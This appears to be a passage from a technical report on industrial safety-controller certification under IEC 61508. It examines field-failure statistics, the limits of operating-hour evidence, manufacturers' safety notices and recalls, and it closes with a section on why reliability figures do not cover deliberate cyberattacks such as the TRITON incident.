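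He has nevertheless taken companies through the SIL 2 assessment, including one that already had ordinary controllers on many offshore platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. The assessment was expensive, but replacing the controllers at sea would have cost far more. For a new plant, he expects the extra hardware and engineering to cost more than a certified controller. Kenexis sells consultancy and design software, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the advantages of certified products.

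If users program a device in an unrestricted language, they cannot justify it by prior use, and the device must comply with Parts 2 and 3 of IEC 61508. A manufacturer could demonstrate that compliance without a certificate, although Marszal takes the requirement to mean that the device needs one.

Prior use makes more sense for valves, the element that dominated the calculation above. A large refinery with 200 similar shut-off valves, each with a λDU of 1,000 FIT, could expect nearly two dangerous undetected failures a year. Within a few years it would have a fair idea of how the valves perform in its own fluids, and its maintenance records may well be better evidence than the certificate. With 200 controllers, each with a λDU of 3 FIT, it would wait about 190 years on average for the first such failure, so someone has to examine the design, and a certifier is usually the only outsider who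 can.

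## Stated failure rates and field records

A refinery with 200 certified controllers may run for many decades before its first dangerous undetected failure, so its own records can't be used to check the rate on the certificate. That requires pooled records from thousands of controllers. EPRI, the utilities' research organisation, pooled such records because its members wanted to know whether they could rely on certificates.

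### The EPRI study

EPRI compared the stated failure rates of certified equipment with field failure data. Andrew Nack, presenting for NEI, summarised the results for the advisory committee at the July 2022 meeting. According to the NRC transcript, EPRI had gathered well over a billion hours of operating experience, and in every case but one, the products failed less often than the rates stated on their certificates.

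The exception failed at a higher rate than stated. EPRI's review helped the manufacturer find systematic problems in its production process, and fixing them brought the failure rate back to the expected level. An FMEDA calculates the failure rate of a device built as designed, so it cannot predict the effect of bad production. The episode is a good argument for counting failures in the field. It also shows a weakness of certification, since the product had a certificate while the factory was making it badly.

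EPRI also found no evidence of common-cause software failures in more than 1.6 billion hours on platforms with a systematic capability of SC 3, according to NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft for the regulator. The draft explains that such a failure requires a hidden defect in the software and an untested condition that triggers it in several channels at about the same time.

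EPRI's own slides, *Risk-Informed Design* (Gibson, 2022), give a total of over 2 billion hours. It isn't clear why the totals differ, but the difference has little effect on the statistics.

The finding could save nuclear plants a lot of money. The NRC required them to analyse what would happen if identical software failed everywhere at once. A plant could avoid this analysis only by installing a second type of equipment or, for simple devices, by testing exhaustively. NEI wanted good development practice under IEC 61508 to count as a third way to avoid it, and offered EPRI's record as evidence that the practice works.

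NRC staff asked NEI to check whether EPRI's report contained evidence that no common-cause failure had occurred and, if it didn't, to explain how the certifier or investigator had reached that conclusion. The check was needed because a database may contain no common-cause failures either because none happened or because nobody investigated the failures closely enough to recognise one. NEI revised the section in response to the request.

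The consultancy Nuclear Automation Engineering objected that the record was "incorrectly correlated to nuclear applications". It also thought that operating history was not enough to rule out common-cause failures, and that NEI's focus on software neglected design defects in digital hardware.

The evidence also covers only the platform, meaning the controller's hardware and built-in software, and not the application programs that plant engineers write. Gibson recommends considering the reliability of the platform, the application and their integration separately, and rates the platform as the most mature of the three. NEI's tracked-changes draft nonetheless includes wording that extrapolates from platform software to application software. This is hard to justify because thousands of plants run the same platform, while an application program may run in only one.

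### What zero failures can show

As explained earlier, T hours without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 3/T with 95 per cent confidence. For EPRI's record, this gives:

3 / (1.6 × 10⁹) = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

Taken at face value, this is in the SIL 4 band for continuous operation, better than the SIL 3 the platforms were meant to support. With 2 billion hours, the limit would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. But the formula assumes that every hour on every controller is a separate chance of failure, and that EPRI would have learned of any failure.

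Identical controllers are not independent trials if the same hidden condition can make them all fail. Suppose a controller counts hundredths of a second since its last restart in a 32-bit counter, and fails when the counter overflows after 497 days. If every plant restarts its controllers at a yearly shutdown, none of them reaches day 497, even if together they accumulate billions of hours. The first plant to postpone its shutdown by six months could lose all its controllers on the same day. As this invented example shows, a large total of operating hours can include none under the condition that triggers a failure.

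The problem is less extreme if the trigger is an event that affects a whole plant, such as an unusual power disturbance. Suppose EPRI's hours came from 18 controllers at each of 1,000 plants over ten years. The 18 controllers at a plant are exposed to the same disturbance, so together they provide roughly one trial. The record then amounts to 10,000 plant-years, or 88 million hours.

The 1.6 billion hours count only in proportion to the share of software failures that users recognise and report. If that share is one in ten, the hours support no stronger a limit than 160 million hours with full reporting. Such a low share is quite possible. A technician who restarts a frozen controller and finds that it works again may not tell the manufacturer, and the restart may erase the evidence. A fault that would stop the software from responding to an emergency also goes unreported if no emergency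 occurs.

Combining different platforms is another problem, because the total is weak evidence about a product that contributed only a small part of it. The table shows how much each of these problems could matter. Its inputs are illustrative, except for the 1.6 billion hours.

| Reading of the record | Effective hours | 95% upper limit per hour | SIL band |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hours independent, all failures reported | 1.6 billion | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
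| One failure in ten reported | 160 million | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 |
| Triggers affect whole plants | 88 million | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 |
| A single platform with 2% of the hours | 32 million | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 |
| Triggers affect whole plants, and one failure in ten reported | 8.8 million | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. Most of the readings still support SIL 3, a good result for the platforms, but they don't show that software common-cause failure is too rare to consider.

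For a safety function that rarely has to act, the number of real emergencies is more informative than the number of hours. If each of the 18,000 controllers faced one emergency in ten years, and none failed because of its software, the limit would be 3/18,000, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per demand.

Experts disagree about how often a computing unit fails on demand because of a mistake in its specification or design. Azarm and Khericha (2020) compared published estimates in *Assessment of Technical Feasibility of Risk-Informed Approaches and Gaps*, a report for the NRC. The probability is 10⁻⁴ in some EPRI reports, but 10⁻⁵ in another EPRI report and in IEC 61508. A record of 18,000 successful demands is compatible with both figures, so it can't settle the disagreement. The data behind the standard's estimates are not public, and Azarm and Khericha concluded that someone needs to examine the technical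 basis for them. Three of the four non-nuclear industries they reviewed use reliability data for certified equipment directly in their risk calculations.

### The failures that are hardest to count

Nack's statement that certified rates are mostly conservative also needs careful reading, because a controller's failure rate is really several rates of very different sizes. Rockwell Automation's *Logix SIS Safety Data* gives these figures for a single controller:

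| Type of failure | FIT |
|---|---|
| Dangerous, undetected | 6.4 |
| Dangerous, detected | 654 |
| Safe | 661 |
| No effect on the safety function, or in a part not used for it | 2,580 |

The diagnostics should detect nearly all of these failures, and only about one in 600 is dangerous and undetected. An investigator with 50 million hours of good records would expect to see almost 200 detected failures, plenty to check their rate. The same records would contain 0.3 dangerous undetected failures on average, so seeing none would be likely even if the true rate were three times the stated one.

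A field study can confirm a controller's total failure rate long before it can confirm the part that determines its PFDavg. The low figure for that part, 6.4 FIT, depends mainly on the claim that the diagnostics miss very little. Fault injection tests support that claim, but operating hours provide little further evidence for it until a very large number have accumulated.

Owners may never discover some dangerous undetected failures. Rockwell's figures apply for a mission time of up to 20 years, after which the owner has to replace the controller. If no proof test reveals a hidden fault and no emergency occurs, the owner scraps the faulty controller without ever recording a failure.

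### No uncertified comparison group

Vesna Dimitrijevic, a member of the advisory committee, asked Nack whether EPRI had data on uncertified products. EPRI had none. It wanted to know whether certified equipment was reliable enough to depend on, and the project did not include a comparison. Dimitrijevic said such data would be very interesting for risk analysis because analysts don't really know how the reliability of safety equipment compares with that of ordinary equipment.

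Without the comparison, the study can support the claim that certified controllers are reliable, but not that certification made them reliable. A company that pays for an assessment probably takes safety seriously already, and has probably spent more on design than a company that sells cheap controllers for packaging machines. Its products might have been just as reliable without the certificate.

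Vicki Bier defended certification on grounds that don't depend on a difference in average failure rates. She said that a buyer has less assurance about uncertified equipment, though it is not necessarily less reliable. It might perform very well for ten years and then become terrible, because nobody holds the manufacturer to the same standard. This is plausible, though the exception in EPRI's data shows that a certified product can also get worse when production goes wrong.

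Nack added that manufacturers seeking certification have a reason to collect failure data, while others often don't. This is a benefit of certification, as he said, but it also makes a fair comparison difficult, because a manufacturer that keeps poor records will appear to have few failures.

The most practical comparison would probably use manufacturers that sell both a safety controller and an ordinary one. The two products often share components, customers and a repair department, which would remove many of the differences between companies. An investigator would still have to allow for differences in how plants use the two products. Ordinary controllers act all day, so their failures are obvious, while a fault in a safety controller may go unnoticed for years.

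### Predicted rates and plant records

Sensors and valves fail often enough for plant records to be useful. The best-known collection is OREDA, in which oil and gas companies have pooled maintenance records since the 1980s. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, draws heavily on OREDA for its PDS Data Handbook, which many engineers use for reliability calculations.

Failure rates based on field records tend to be several times higher than those from a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). An FMEDA of a certified pressure transmitter often gives fewer than 100 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours (FIT), while the PDS handbook gives a few hundred. For a shutdown valve with its actuator, an FMEDA may give several hundred FIT, compared with around 2,000 in the handbook.

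Engineers now use the more pessimistic figures in ordinary practice. In the 61508 Association example described earlier, three pressure transmitters have a combined PFDavg of 2.36 × 10⁻⁴. Working backwards through the formulas gives about 500 FIT for each transmitter. If the plant also tests the valves yearly, their combined PFDavg of 1.05 × 10⁻³ implies about 2,200 FIT for each valve.

Much of the gap comes from what people count as a failure. Suppose a plant has 200 pressure transmitters and finds four dangerous undetected failures in five years (an invented case). That is 8.76 million hours, so the observed rate is:

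4 / (8.76 × 10⁶) = 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about 460 FIT

The technicians find that dirt had blocked the small pipe between the process and the sensor on two of the transmitters. On the third, somebody had closed an isolation valve for maintenance and forgotten to reopen it. Only the fourth had a faulty circuit. The manufacturer would count only that failure, which gives 114 FIT, and may never hear about the other three.

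exida's *Combining field failure data* describes both sides of this problem. Industry databases can be thorough, with records of product failures as well as site failures such as maintenance errors. Manufacturers that study their warranty returns tend to define failure narrowly, so they classify many of the returned items as something else. Many broken devices never go back in the first place, especially once the warranty has expired and a replacement costs less than the paperwork.

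Process conditions also affect failure rates. Goble reported in a 2012 column for exida that the calculated failure rate of one device varied by a factor of more than four between sites, and that one site had a high rate. A difference that large in the valve's failure rate would be more than enough for the pressure trip to lose SIL 2. NASA's equipment operates in more extreme conditions. Azarm and Khericha explain that heat and radiation cause it to fail more often, so NASA generally relies on data for the specific component.

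exida's defence of the FMEDA is that the analysis gives a rate for the product, while plant records mix the product with the way people treat it. A well-run plant would be badly served by an average that includes other companies' blocked pipes and careless repairs. A newly designed transmitter has no field record anyway, so the manufacturer has to predict its failure rate from its components. exida also uses field data to check its predictions. exida's *Who cares about field failure data?* calls industry databases an excellent source but advises extreme care with the assumptions in studies of manufacturers' returns. The company offers a free website with upper and lower limits for many categories of equipment, so an engineer can spot a stated rate that looks too good.

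This is a fair defence of the method, though exida has a commercial interest in making it because it sells the analyses. But a blocked pipe disables the pressure trip just as a broken circuit does. An engineer who uses the product rate has to add the site's own failures elsewhere in the calculation, and they are easy to forget because the certificate doesn't include them. Plant records are the safer starting point for a valve in dirty service, while the FMEDA may well be more accurate for a new transmitter in clean service.

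Neither source justifies much precision. With only four failures, chance alone gives the transmitters' true rate a 95 per cent range of about 120 to 1,170 FIT. For the single faulty circuit, the range is about 3 to 640 FIT. The Association's example ends with a risk reduction factor of 777, the inverse of the PFDavg. If the failure rates were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be anything from about 260 to 2,300, which could fall in either the SIL 2 or the SIL 3 band. Engineers should treat a stated failure rate as good to about an order of magnitude, and leave a comfortable margin when a calculation only just reaches its target.

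### Recent records from nuclear plants

American nuclear plants must report significant events to the NRC, so their reports should be a good source of independent evidence on digital controls. Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the available evidence in a June 2026 report for the NRC, and Liu, Ma and Lane presented the work at a conference that July in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (2026). The review used event reports from 2016 to 2023 and industry failure records from 1997 to 2023.

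The reliability of these systems was hard to quantify even with 26 years of industry records. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to limited operating experience and inconsistent classification of failures. They call for better identification of the devices involved, and for data on the devices' operating hours or number of demands. A list of failures alone can reveal common causes, but calculating a failure rate also requires the hours or demands.

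The study doesn't provide the comparison Dimitrijevic wanted. To separate certified from uncertified equipment, an analyst needs at least the exact model and version of each device, and the records often lack that detail. Few of the failures could have involved a controller that a plant accepted based on its certificate, because no American plant had used the new procedure by July 2022.

The laboratory recommends that the NRC consider adding failures of digital controls to its existing system for collecting and coding reliability data. If the NRC does so, including a field for the certificate number would take little extra work. In about ten years, analysts might then be able to make the comparison with data that neither the manufacturers nor the certifiers had selected.

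### A billion hours without failure

Some manufacturers of safety controllers advertise a billion operating hours without a failure. They presumably mean that they know of no case in which their controller failed to act in an emergency, since something must have broken in that time. At Rockwell's stated rates, a billion hours would produce about 3,900 failures that the controller detects.

Even if this is true, it may add little to what is already on the data sheet. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of operation, which would include 11,400 emergencies if each controller faced one every ten years. A single controller with a dangerous undetected failure rate of 6.4 FIT and perfect yearly tests has a PFDavg of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the expected number of failures in those emergencies is 0.3. A record with no failures is therefore likely at the stated rate, and there would still be a 38 per cent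 chance of one if the true rate were three times as high.

The operating hours are usually an estimate, because a manufacturer knows how many controllers it has shipped but not how many are running, kept as spares or scrapped. If a third are not in use, the true total is 670 million hours, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate by half. Missing failure reports could raise that limit tenfold.

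Manufacturers depend on their customers for those reports. In a 2011 column for exida, Goble recalled once assuming that operating companies always kept accurate records of failed equipment, and that someone investigated each failure and found its root cause. That assumption is unsafe because staff hurrying to restart a plant may not record or investigate every failure.

To verify a claim of this kind, an independent investigator would need:

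- the number of controllers in service, by hardware and software version, with start-up and removal dates from the owners
- the manufacturer's definition of a failure, and every returned unit or complaint that it decided not to count
- the number of real emergencies and realistic tests, with the controller's logs for each
- proof test results from a sample of plants that the manufacturer did not choose
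- the manufacturer's safety notices and software corrections for the same period

The proof test results would be the most valuable, because they can reveal dangerous faults that no emergency has yet exposed. Plants already pay for these tests, but many record only that the device passed after the technician had finished working on it. If a technician frees a stuck valve, retests it and writes "pass", the failure disappears from the record. Also writing down how the technician found the device would take a minute and make the data far more useful.

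## Defects found after certification

A certifier examines a product once, but the manufacturer keeps changing it for years, and customers may find faults that the assessors missed. Manufacturers announce some of these faults in safety notices, which are the best public evidence of what assessors miss. The notices are scattered, though, and rarely mention the certificate.

### Changes to a certified product

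If the manufacturer of the pressure sensor can no longer buy a chip used in the sensor and wants to use another, IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis first. Engineers work out which parts of the safety argument depend on the old chip. The new chip may have a different failure rate, which changes the FMEDA. It may also tolerate less heat, or fail in ways that the diagnostics don't detect. The manufacturer then repeats the design and test steps that the change affects, and updates the safety manual if necessary.

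The certifier reviews this work and decides how much to reassess. Under Intertek's *Functional Safety (FS) Certification*, only the body that issued the certificate may approve a change that affects the integrity level, and a manufacturer that makes such a change without approval loses the certificate. But the manufacturer first has to recognise that a change affects safety, so a firmware correction that looks cosmetic may never reach the certifier.

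Changes also affect companies further down the supply chain. CODESYS supplies software that other companies build into safety controllers for functions up to SIL 2 (CODESYS, 2026). The software's release document lists the versions of the main components, and the licence holder signs it. A controller maker that adopts a new release needs its own impact analysis.

The certifier records the result in a list of approved versions, like the one for Rockwell's AADvance controller. In TÜV Rheinland's *Revision List* (2022) and two older lists in the same document, every entry in the "certification status" column is "Valid". Firmware 1.40 is marked valid in the 2021 list but is missing from the 2022 one. An owner who still runs it can't tell from the lists whether TÜV Rheinland considers it unsafe or just out of date.

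Version lists help only if the plant receives the right firmware. In July 2018, Rockwell Automation admitted that it had mistakenly bundled firmware that lacked TÜV certification for some of its GuardLogix safety controllers. Its notice, *Firmware Version 20.019 Not TUV SIL Certified for 1756-L6xS GuardLogix Safety Controllers* (2018), tells users to go back to version 20.018. The company removed the bundle from its download site but warned that DVDs shipped after the notice might still contain it. Rockwell also stated that the changes in 20.019 did not affect safety. That may well have been true, but re-assessment exists so that manufacturers don't decide this alone.

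### Surveillance, expiry and withdrawal

Surveillance means the certifier's periodic checks on the manufacturer after certification. exida reviews engineering changes, the history of field failures and changes to the development process. It prints the date of the next audit on the certificate, so a buyer can see whether the manufacturer has let the audits lapse. The certificate it issued for Pepperl+Fuchs in October 2022 lists the next audit as due three years later.

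According to exida, many certification programmes under IEC 61508 require no surveillance audits. This is a claim about its competitors, but Intertek's rules partly support it. They allow several types of certification from an international guide, including type 1a, which covers the samples tested and includes no surveillance.

Even regular audits are a slow way to find a dangerous fault, because up to three years may pass between them. Plants therefore depend on the manufacturer to collect complaints, investigate them and warn its customers promptly.

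Many certificates also expire. Intertek's are valid for five years, and the one that TÜV SÜD issued for the PNOZmulti 2 in 2026 runs until April 2031. Expiry makes the manufacturer return for a review, which is useful if the standard has changed. Expiry is a poor warning to owners, because a controller may run for 20 years and its certificate may lapse only because the manufacturer has stopped selling that model.

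If a certifier confirms that a product doesn't meet the requirements, ISO/IEC 17065 lets it keep the certificate in force under conditions such as extra surveillance, narrow the certificate's scope, or suspend or withdraw the certificate. The certifier must then correct its public information, but the standard doesn't require it to publish the reasons.

Certifiers of equipment for explosive atmospheres have more detailed arrangements for handling defects. Their international system, IECEx, has a procedure for suspending and cancelling certificates that covers notifying regulators, the complainant and recipients of the product. It treats faults that affect products already supplied separately from those that don't. The public can follow the outcome in the IECEx online certificate system. Functional safety has no common system of this kind.

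### Triconex programs that did not run

In 2010 and 2011, Invensys warned its customers about a dangerous fault in TriStation 1131, the software engineers use to program Triconex controllers. TÜV Rheinland had certified one of these controllers, the TRICON, for functions up to SIL 3. *Product Alert Notice #22* (2011) is the third revision of the warning.

An application for the controller consists of several programs. An "implementation list" determines which of them run and in what order, and each program on it has a number. An engineer can send the whole application to the controller (Download All) or only the programs that have changed (Download Changes). The fault arose because TriStation did not treat a change to the list as a change to a program.

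If an engineer deleted several programs from the list and put them back, TriStation might give them new numbers while the controller kept the old ones. Suppose A was number 5 and B was number 6, and TriStation swapped their numbers. If the engineer had also edited A, TriStation would presumably send it to the controller as number 6, replacing B. The controller would then run A twice and B not at all.

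Version 4.6 could also corrupt the application when engineers used the emulator, which imitates the controller on a computer. It renumbered the programs whenever an engineer sent the complete application to the emulator. The corruption could occur if the engineer changed the list of programs, tested it on the emulator as a precaution and then sent only the changes to the plant.

If B were the pressure trip, the valve would stay open while the pressure climbed. The TRICON's three channels would give no protection, because all three would run the same wrong list and their outputs would match.

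Invensys fixed the emulator problem in version 4.7.0 and the second problem in version 4.9.0. In revision 2 of the notice, it told users that there was no fix yet for the second problem. To find out whether they had the fault, users checked a log for changes to the list since their last complete download. If there were any, they had to contact Invensys. The notice does not state how the company discovered the fault or whether any plant had lost a safety function.

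It also does not mention TÜV Rheinland or the certificate. The 2006 certification required version 4.1 or later of the programming software, and every release from 4.1 to 4.8.0 had the fault. Unless a later list of approved software narrowed the choice, an owner could meet this condition and still lose a safety program.

### The same kind of fault nine years later

Rockwell Automation's *Studio 5000 Logix Designer V31 and V32 Safety Routines Will Not Execute* (2020) describes a very similar fault in the programming software for two families of GuardLogix safety controllers and warns of "the loss of safety function".

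If an engineer compacted a project file, chose to delete its cached data, and then went online and generated a safety signature, the file was faulty from then on. A safety signature is a code calculated from the program. Engineers can use it later to check that nobody has altered the program.

The next download failed with an error message. If a technician deleted the signature and tried again, the download would succeed, but the safety routines would not run. If the technician then created a new signature and downloaded the program again, no error appeared. The signature correctly showed that the program was unchanged, but the program's safety routines were empty.

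Rockwell notes that the file stays faulty no matter how much time passes before the next download. A plant could therefore test its safety program properly, store the file, and encounter the fault only years later, when it replaces a broken controller. The plant should retest every safety function after the replacement, which would reveal the fault.

When Rockwell issued the notice, it was still working on corrected software. In the meantime, it suggested a simple and effective check, which was for users to copy the program back from the controller and look for empty routines. Either manufacturer could have built such a comparison into its programming software, and an assessor could have asked for it when reviewing the safety concept.

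Rockwell Automation's *Error with RSLogix 5000 Studio 5000 Safety Configuration Signature* (2017) describes a third case, in which an online change should have closed the connection between a controller and a safety device but left it open. The two could then work with different configurations. Rockwell stressed in both notices that its controller hardware was sound, which is true, but plants cannot use the hardware without the software.

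### The Trusted controller at Savannah River

In July 2010, a safety controller failed at the Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy nuclear facility. The controller monitored the air in a test building for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and was meant to warn workers with both a light and a sound. Staff found only the light on. According to the department's *Firmware Defect in Programmable Logic Controller*, the processor had unexpectedly gone offline, and the system had switched on the light as its safe configuration.

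The processor was a Trusted T8110B from ICS Triplex, a Rockwell company. Rockwell Automation's *Trusted TMR Processor* describes this model as TÜV-certified to SIL 3. The processor's three redundant channels all run the same firmware, so they offer little protection against a firmware defect.

The failure was on the safe side because workers had a warning, even though there may have been no tritium. But an offline processor can't distinguish a false alarm from a real release, so the light protects workers only if they keep responding to it until someone repairs the controller.

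Savannah River could have avoided the failure. In June, ICS Triplex had issued a notice that firmware builds 115 to 127 in the T8110 were defective. The site had build 115 in a T8110B, which the notice did not cover, so it took no action. ICS Triplex explained only after the failure, when the site sent in diagnostic data, that the T8110B had the same defect. Build 128 corrected it.

The Department of Energy advised its managers to make sure staff understand which hardware and firmware versions such notices cover. That seems a little unfair to the site, which had read the notice exactly as written. The manufacturer was much better placed to know which models shared the firmware, and should have checked this in its own impact analysis. The department does not report any effect on the certificate.

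The Trusted family later had a fault that caused needless shutdowns. Rockwell Automation's *Basic Peer-to-Peer Communication False Detection of Link Failure with Potential for Shutdown* (2021) explains that a controller could falsely detect, for a single program cycle, a loss of contact with another controller. This was enough to trip the process in some plants.

The temporary remedy is more worrying than the fault. Rockwell advised users to force the link-status signal to "healthy" until new firmware was ready. This prevents the costly false trips, but presumably also prevents a trip when the link really fails. A plant that forgot to remove the override after updating the firmware would be left with that hidden danger.

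### The light-curtain relays

A light curtain is a row of light beams in front of a dangerous machine. When a hand breaks a beam, a safety relay cuts the power. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (2011) published a recall of two such relays, the ADSR1 and ADSR2, which NHP Electrical Engineering had sold throughout Australia. A combination of failures could leave the relay unable to perform its safety function.

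The phrase "combination of failures" suggests that one fault could stay hidden until a second combined with it to cause damage. Assessors are supposed to look for this. A relay for the higher safety levels should detect the first fault, or at least keep working until it does. An FMEDA that considers one component at a time could miss such a pair of faults, but injecting two faults at once might expose it.

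NHP offered free replacements but did not pay for fitting them, and users had to check whether they owned an affected model. The recall notice doesn't identify who found the fault or mention a certificate. The names suggest that the manufacturer was the Italian company ReeR. TÜV SÜD has since certified ReeR's SR safety interface modules for applications up to SIL 3. If the recalled products belong to the same family, the recall did not end its certification, which would be reasonable for a corrected design. A buyer who looked only at the current certificate would not learn about the recall.

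### Notices from 2024 to 2026

Recent faults in industrial safety controllers appear mostly in manufacturers' security advisories. Rockwell Automation's *Compact GuardLogix® 5370 Denial-Of-Service Vulnerability* (2025) rates a weakness in a safety controller as high severity. The weakness lets someone stop the controller from doing its job, which should make a fail-safe machine stop. When Rockwell published the advisory, it had already corrected the fault and knew of no attack that used it.

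Government recall pages list more fire and gas alarms than controllers. The alarms usually have approvals under their own standards, so their recalls are weaker evidence about IEC 61508 certificates. Their faults are still instructive because the alarms do the same job as the sensor in a safety function.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *New Cosmos USA Recalls Combination Natural and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024) covers about 26,360 household alarms. After an alert that lasts less than four minutes, the alarm can go into a sleep mode and miss a new leak, which is a clear example of a systematic failure.

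In Britain, the government notice *Product Recall* covers a smoke detector from Xtralis and System Sensor that may fail to detect a fire. According to the notice, 57 units are affected and all are traceable. The Fire Industry Association's *Product Recall* (18 August 2026) covers fire alarm systems from Bull Products and Cygnus Group. A manufacturing defect in the network control unit can interrupt communication, which may delay an alarm. The companies are replacing all the affected units.

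Dräger's *Drager Sentinel 7000 (Electronic Control Unit)* (2025) reports an intermittent fault in an electronic component of a control unit for breathing apparatus. Dräger found the fault through its own product surveillance and believes it affects only a small number of units. Intermittent faults are especially hard to find in a laboratory because the sample may work during the test.

### Which steps could have caught the faults

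The table sorts the main cases by cause. The last column is a judgement made with hindsight.

| Case | Cause | Effect | Step that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triconex programs, 2011 | Programming tool | Dangerous, with no alarm | Review of how the tool updates the controller |
| GuardLogix routines, 2020 | Programming tool | Dangerous, after one error message | Safety concept review that required a check of the downloaded program |
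| Trusted processor, 2010 | Firmware | Fell back to its safe configuration | Software review and long-running tests |
| Trusted link, 2021 | Firmware | Needless shutdown | Timing tests with several linked controllers |
| Household gas alarms, 2024 | Probably software | Could miss a new leak | Tests with short, repeated leaks |
| Light-curtain relays, 2011 | Probably components | Dangerous | Fault injection with two faults |
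| Breathing apparatus, 2025 | Component | Intermittent fault | Component selection and stress tests |
| Fire alarm systems, 2026 | Production | Late alarm | Factory inspection |
| Uncertified firmware, 2018 | Release process | None reported | Surveillance of how the manufacturer packages releases |

The tool faults are the hardest to excuse, because the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires developers to consider how a programming tool could fail and corrupt the program that runs in the controller. But testing alone would have been an unreliable way to find either fault, because each needed several ordinary actions in a particular order. Even with only 20 commands, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five. An assessor would have been more likely to find the faults by asking how the tool would check that the right programs were running.

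An assessor who tests a good sample cannot find production faults in other units. Rockwell Automation's *Trusted T8160 / T8160C TMR Interface Module May Not Start* (2017) traces loose internal connections to 30 modules made in September 2014. One or more of a module's three channels could stop, with a flashing light as a warning. Rockwell issued the notice nearly three years after making the modules. Some had already been returned for repair under an earlier notice, but the repair had not removed this fault.

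A bad part can also remain in production for years. According to FM Approvals' *Product Safety Notification for Detcon Inc. TP-524D, TP-524DK and TP-524DS*, Detcon fitted glass that did not meet its specification to toxic gas detectors from April 2010 to June 2018. FM Approvals, an American certifier, had approved the detectors in May 2011. The glass affected their protection against igniting an explosion, which was what the approval covered. Surveillance is meant to catch such defects, but it can take years to do so.

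Few notices explain how a fault came to light. In the Savannah River case, a user found the fault when the controller failed. In another case, Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated a portable gas detector and found that its software configuration could cause false readings (HSE, 2011). It told workers to stop using the detectors until someone had verified the configuration. None of the notices attributes the discovery to a certifier's surveillance audit. The audits may still be useful, because a fault that an auditor finds before a release reaches customers needs no notice.

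### Why the notices cannot give a failure rate

Safety notices seldom give the number of failures or the operating hours needed to calculate a failure rate. Invensys describes a way for programs to stop running but does not report how often this happened. Every TRICON with the old software had the fault, but perhaps only a few owners ever performed the steps that triggered it.

The 30 Trusted modules illustrate the problem with operating hours. Suppose three of them stopped during the 33 months between manufacture and the notice (an invented figure). If all 30 ran throughout, they accumulated about 723,000 hours, so the failure rate of the batch is:

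3 / 723,000 = 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about 4,100 FIT

The failure rate for the product as a whole depends on how many modules of this type Rockwell had in service, which its notice does not give. If all of them were in service for the same period and no others failed, the three failures would give a rate of about 41 FIT for 3,000 modules, or about 410 FIT for 300.

The notices cited here are also not a random sample. Rockwell appears often partly because Border States, an American distributor, keeps copies of Rockwell's notices on a public website. Other manufacturers may send theirs only to registered customers. Counting notices could make a careful company look worse than one that ignores complaints.

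The severity of a notice also depends on the manufacturer's judgement. Rockwell disclosed the uncertified firmware in a "product notice", a category for commercial or customer satisfaction concerns, and reserved "product safety advisory" for possible harm. The advisories cover defects ranging from the loss of every safety routine to faults in particular arrangements of inputs. For example, Rockwell Automation (2017) warned that certain pairs of channels on a safety module needed rewiring, external protection or regular manual tests until the owner could replace the module.

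The largest gap in the public record is what happens to certificates after a defect is found. Certifiers publish lists of valid certificates but few withdrawals. An entry may disappear because the product was dangerous or because the manufacturer stopped paying to certify a model that no longer sells. Nobody outside the certifiers can therefore say how often defects lead to withdrawn certificates.

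Certifiers can publish more about defects, as FM Approvals has done. Its *Product Safety Notification (Related to a Product Recall) for Siemens AG SIMATIC* concerns ordinary input modules with an incorrectly spaced transformer, which could expose people to dangerous voltages. The one-page notice gives the production dates, the affected and corrected versions, the date when Siemens reported the fault, and the approval status, which was still "FM Approved". Readers may wonder why the modules kept their approval. A functional safety certifier could publish the same details for every defect it learns of. Adding the number of units sold would help analysts begin to estimate the operating hours.

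## Deliberate attack and security certificates

The Triconex and GuardLogix faults described earlier arose when an engineer happened to perform several ordinary actions in a particular order. An attacker who knows that order can cause the faults on purpose. A calculated failure probability describes how often dangerous conditions arise by chance, so it doesn't measure how well a controller withstands someone who creates them deliberately.

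### Why failure probabilities do not cover attack

Suppose the controller in the pressure trip has a software flaw that disables the trip whenever a message contains one particular 64-bit number (an invented example). There are about 1.84 × 10¹⁹ such numbers. If the controller received 1,000 random messages every second, the average wait for the fatal one would be:

1.84 × 10¹⁹ / (1,000 × 3.16 × 10⁷) = 5.8 × 10⁸ years

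A reliability engineer could safely ignore a fault that occurs by chance once in 580 million years, but somebody who knows the number that triggers it can cause it with one message. Schneider Electric, which now makes the TRICON, advertises more than a billion hours of operation with no failure on demand, but even a perfect record of that kind would not include a case of the controller receiving that message.

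Attackers also undermine the assumption that failures are independent. The earlier estimate that the pressure trip would fail once in 187 years holds only if the rise in pressure and the failure of the trip have unrelated causes. An intruder who controls both the plant's ordinary control system and its safety controller can disable the trip and then raise the pressure. ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial cyber incidents, said that malware in a safety system could be "very damaging" alongside malware that affects the process, although it does not make a healthy process misbehave by itself (quoted in an alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2017).

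Analysts can still estimate how likely an attack on a particular plant is. The estimate can't go on a data sheet next to the FIT figures, because it depends on who wants to harm the plant and what they know, and it can change in a day if somebody discloses a flaw.

### The attack on a Saudi refinery

In 2017, intruders put malware, commonly called TRITON, into Triconex safety controllers at the Petro Rabigh refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia et al., 2022) describes the incident as the first publicly reported case of such malware targeting a safety system.

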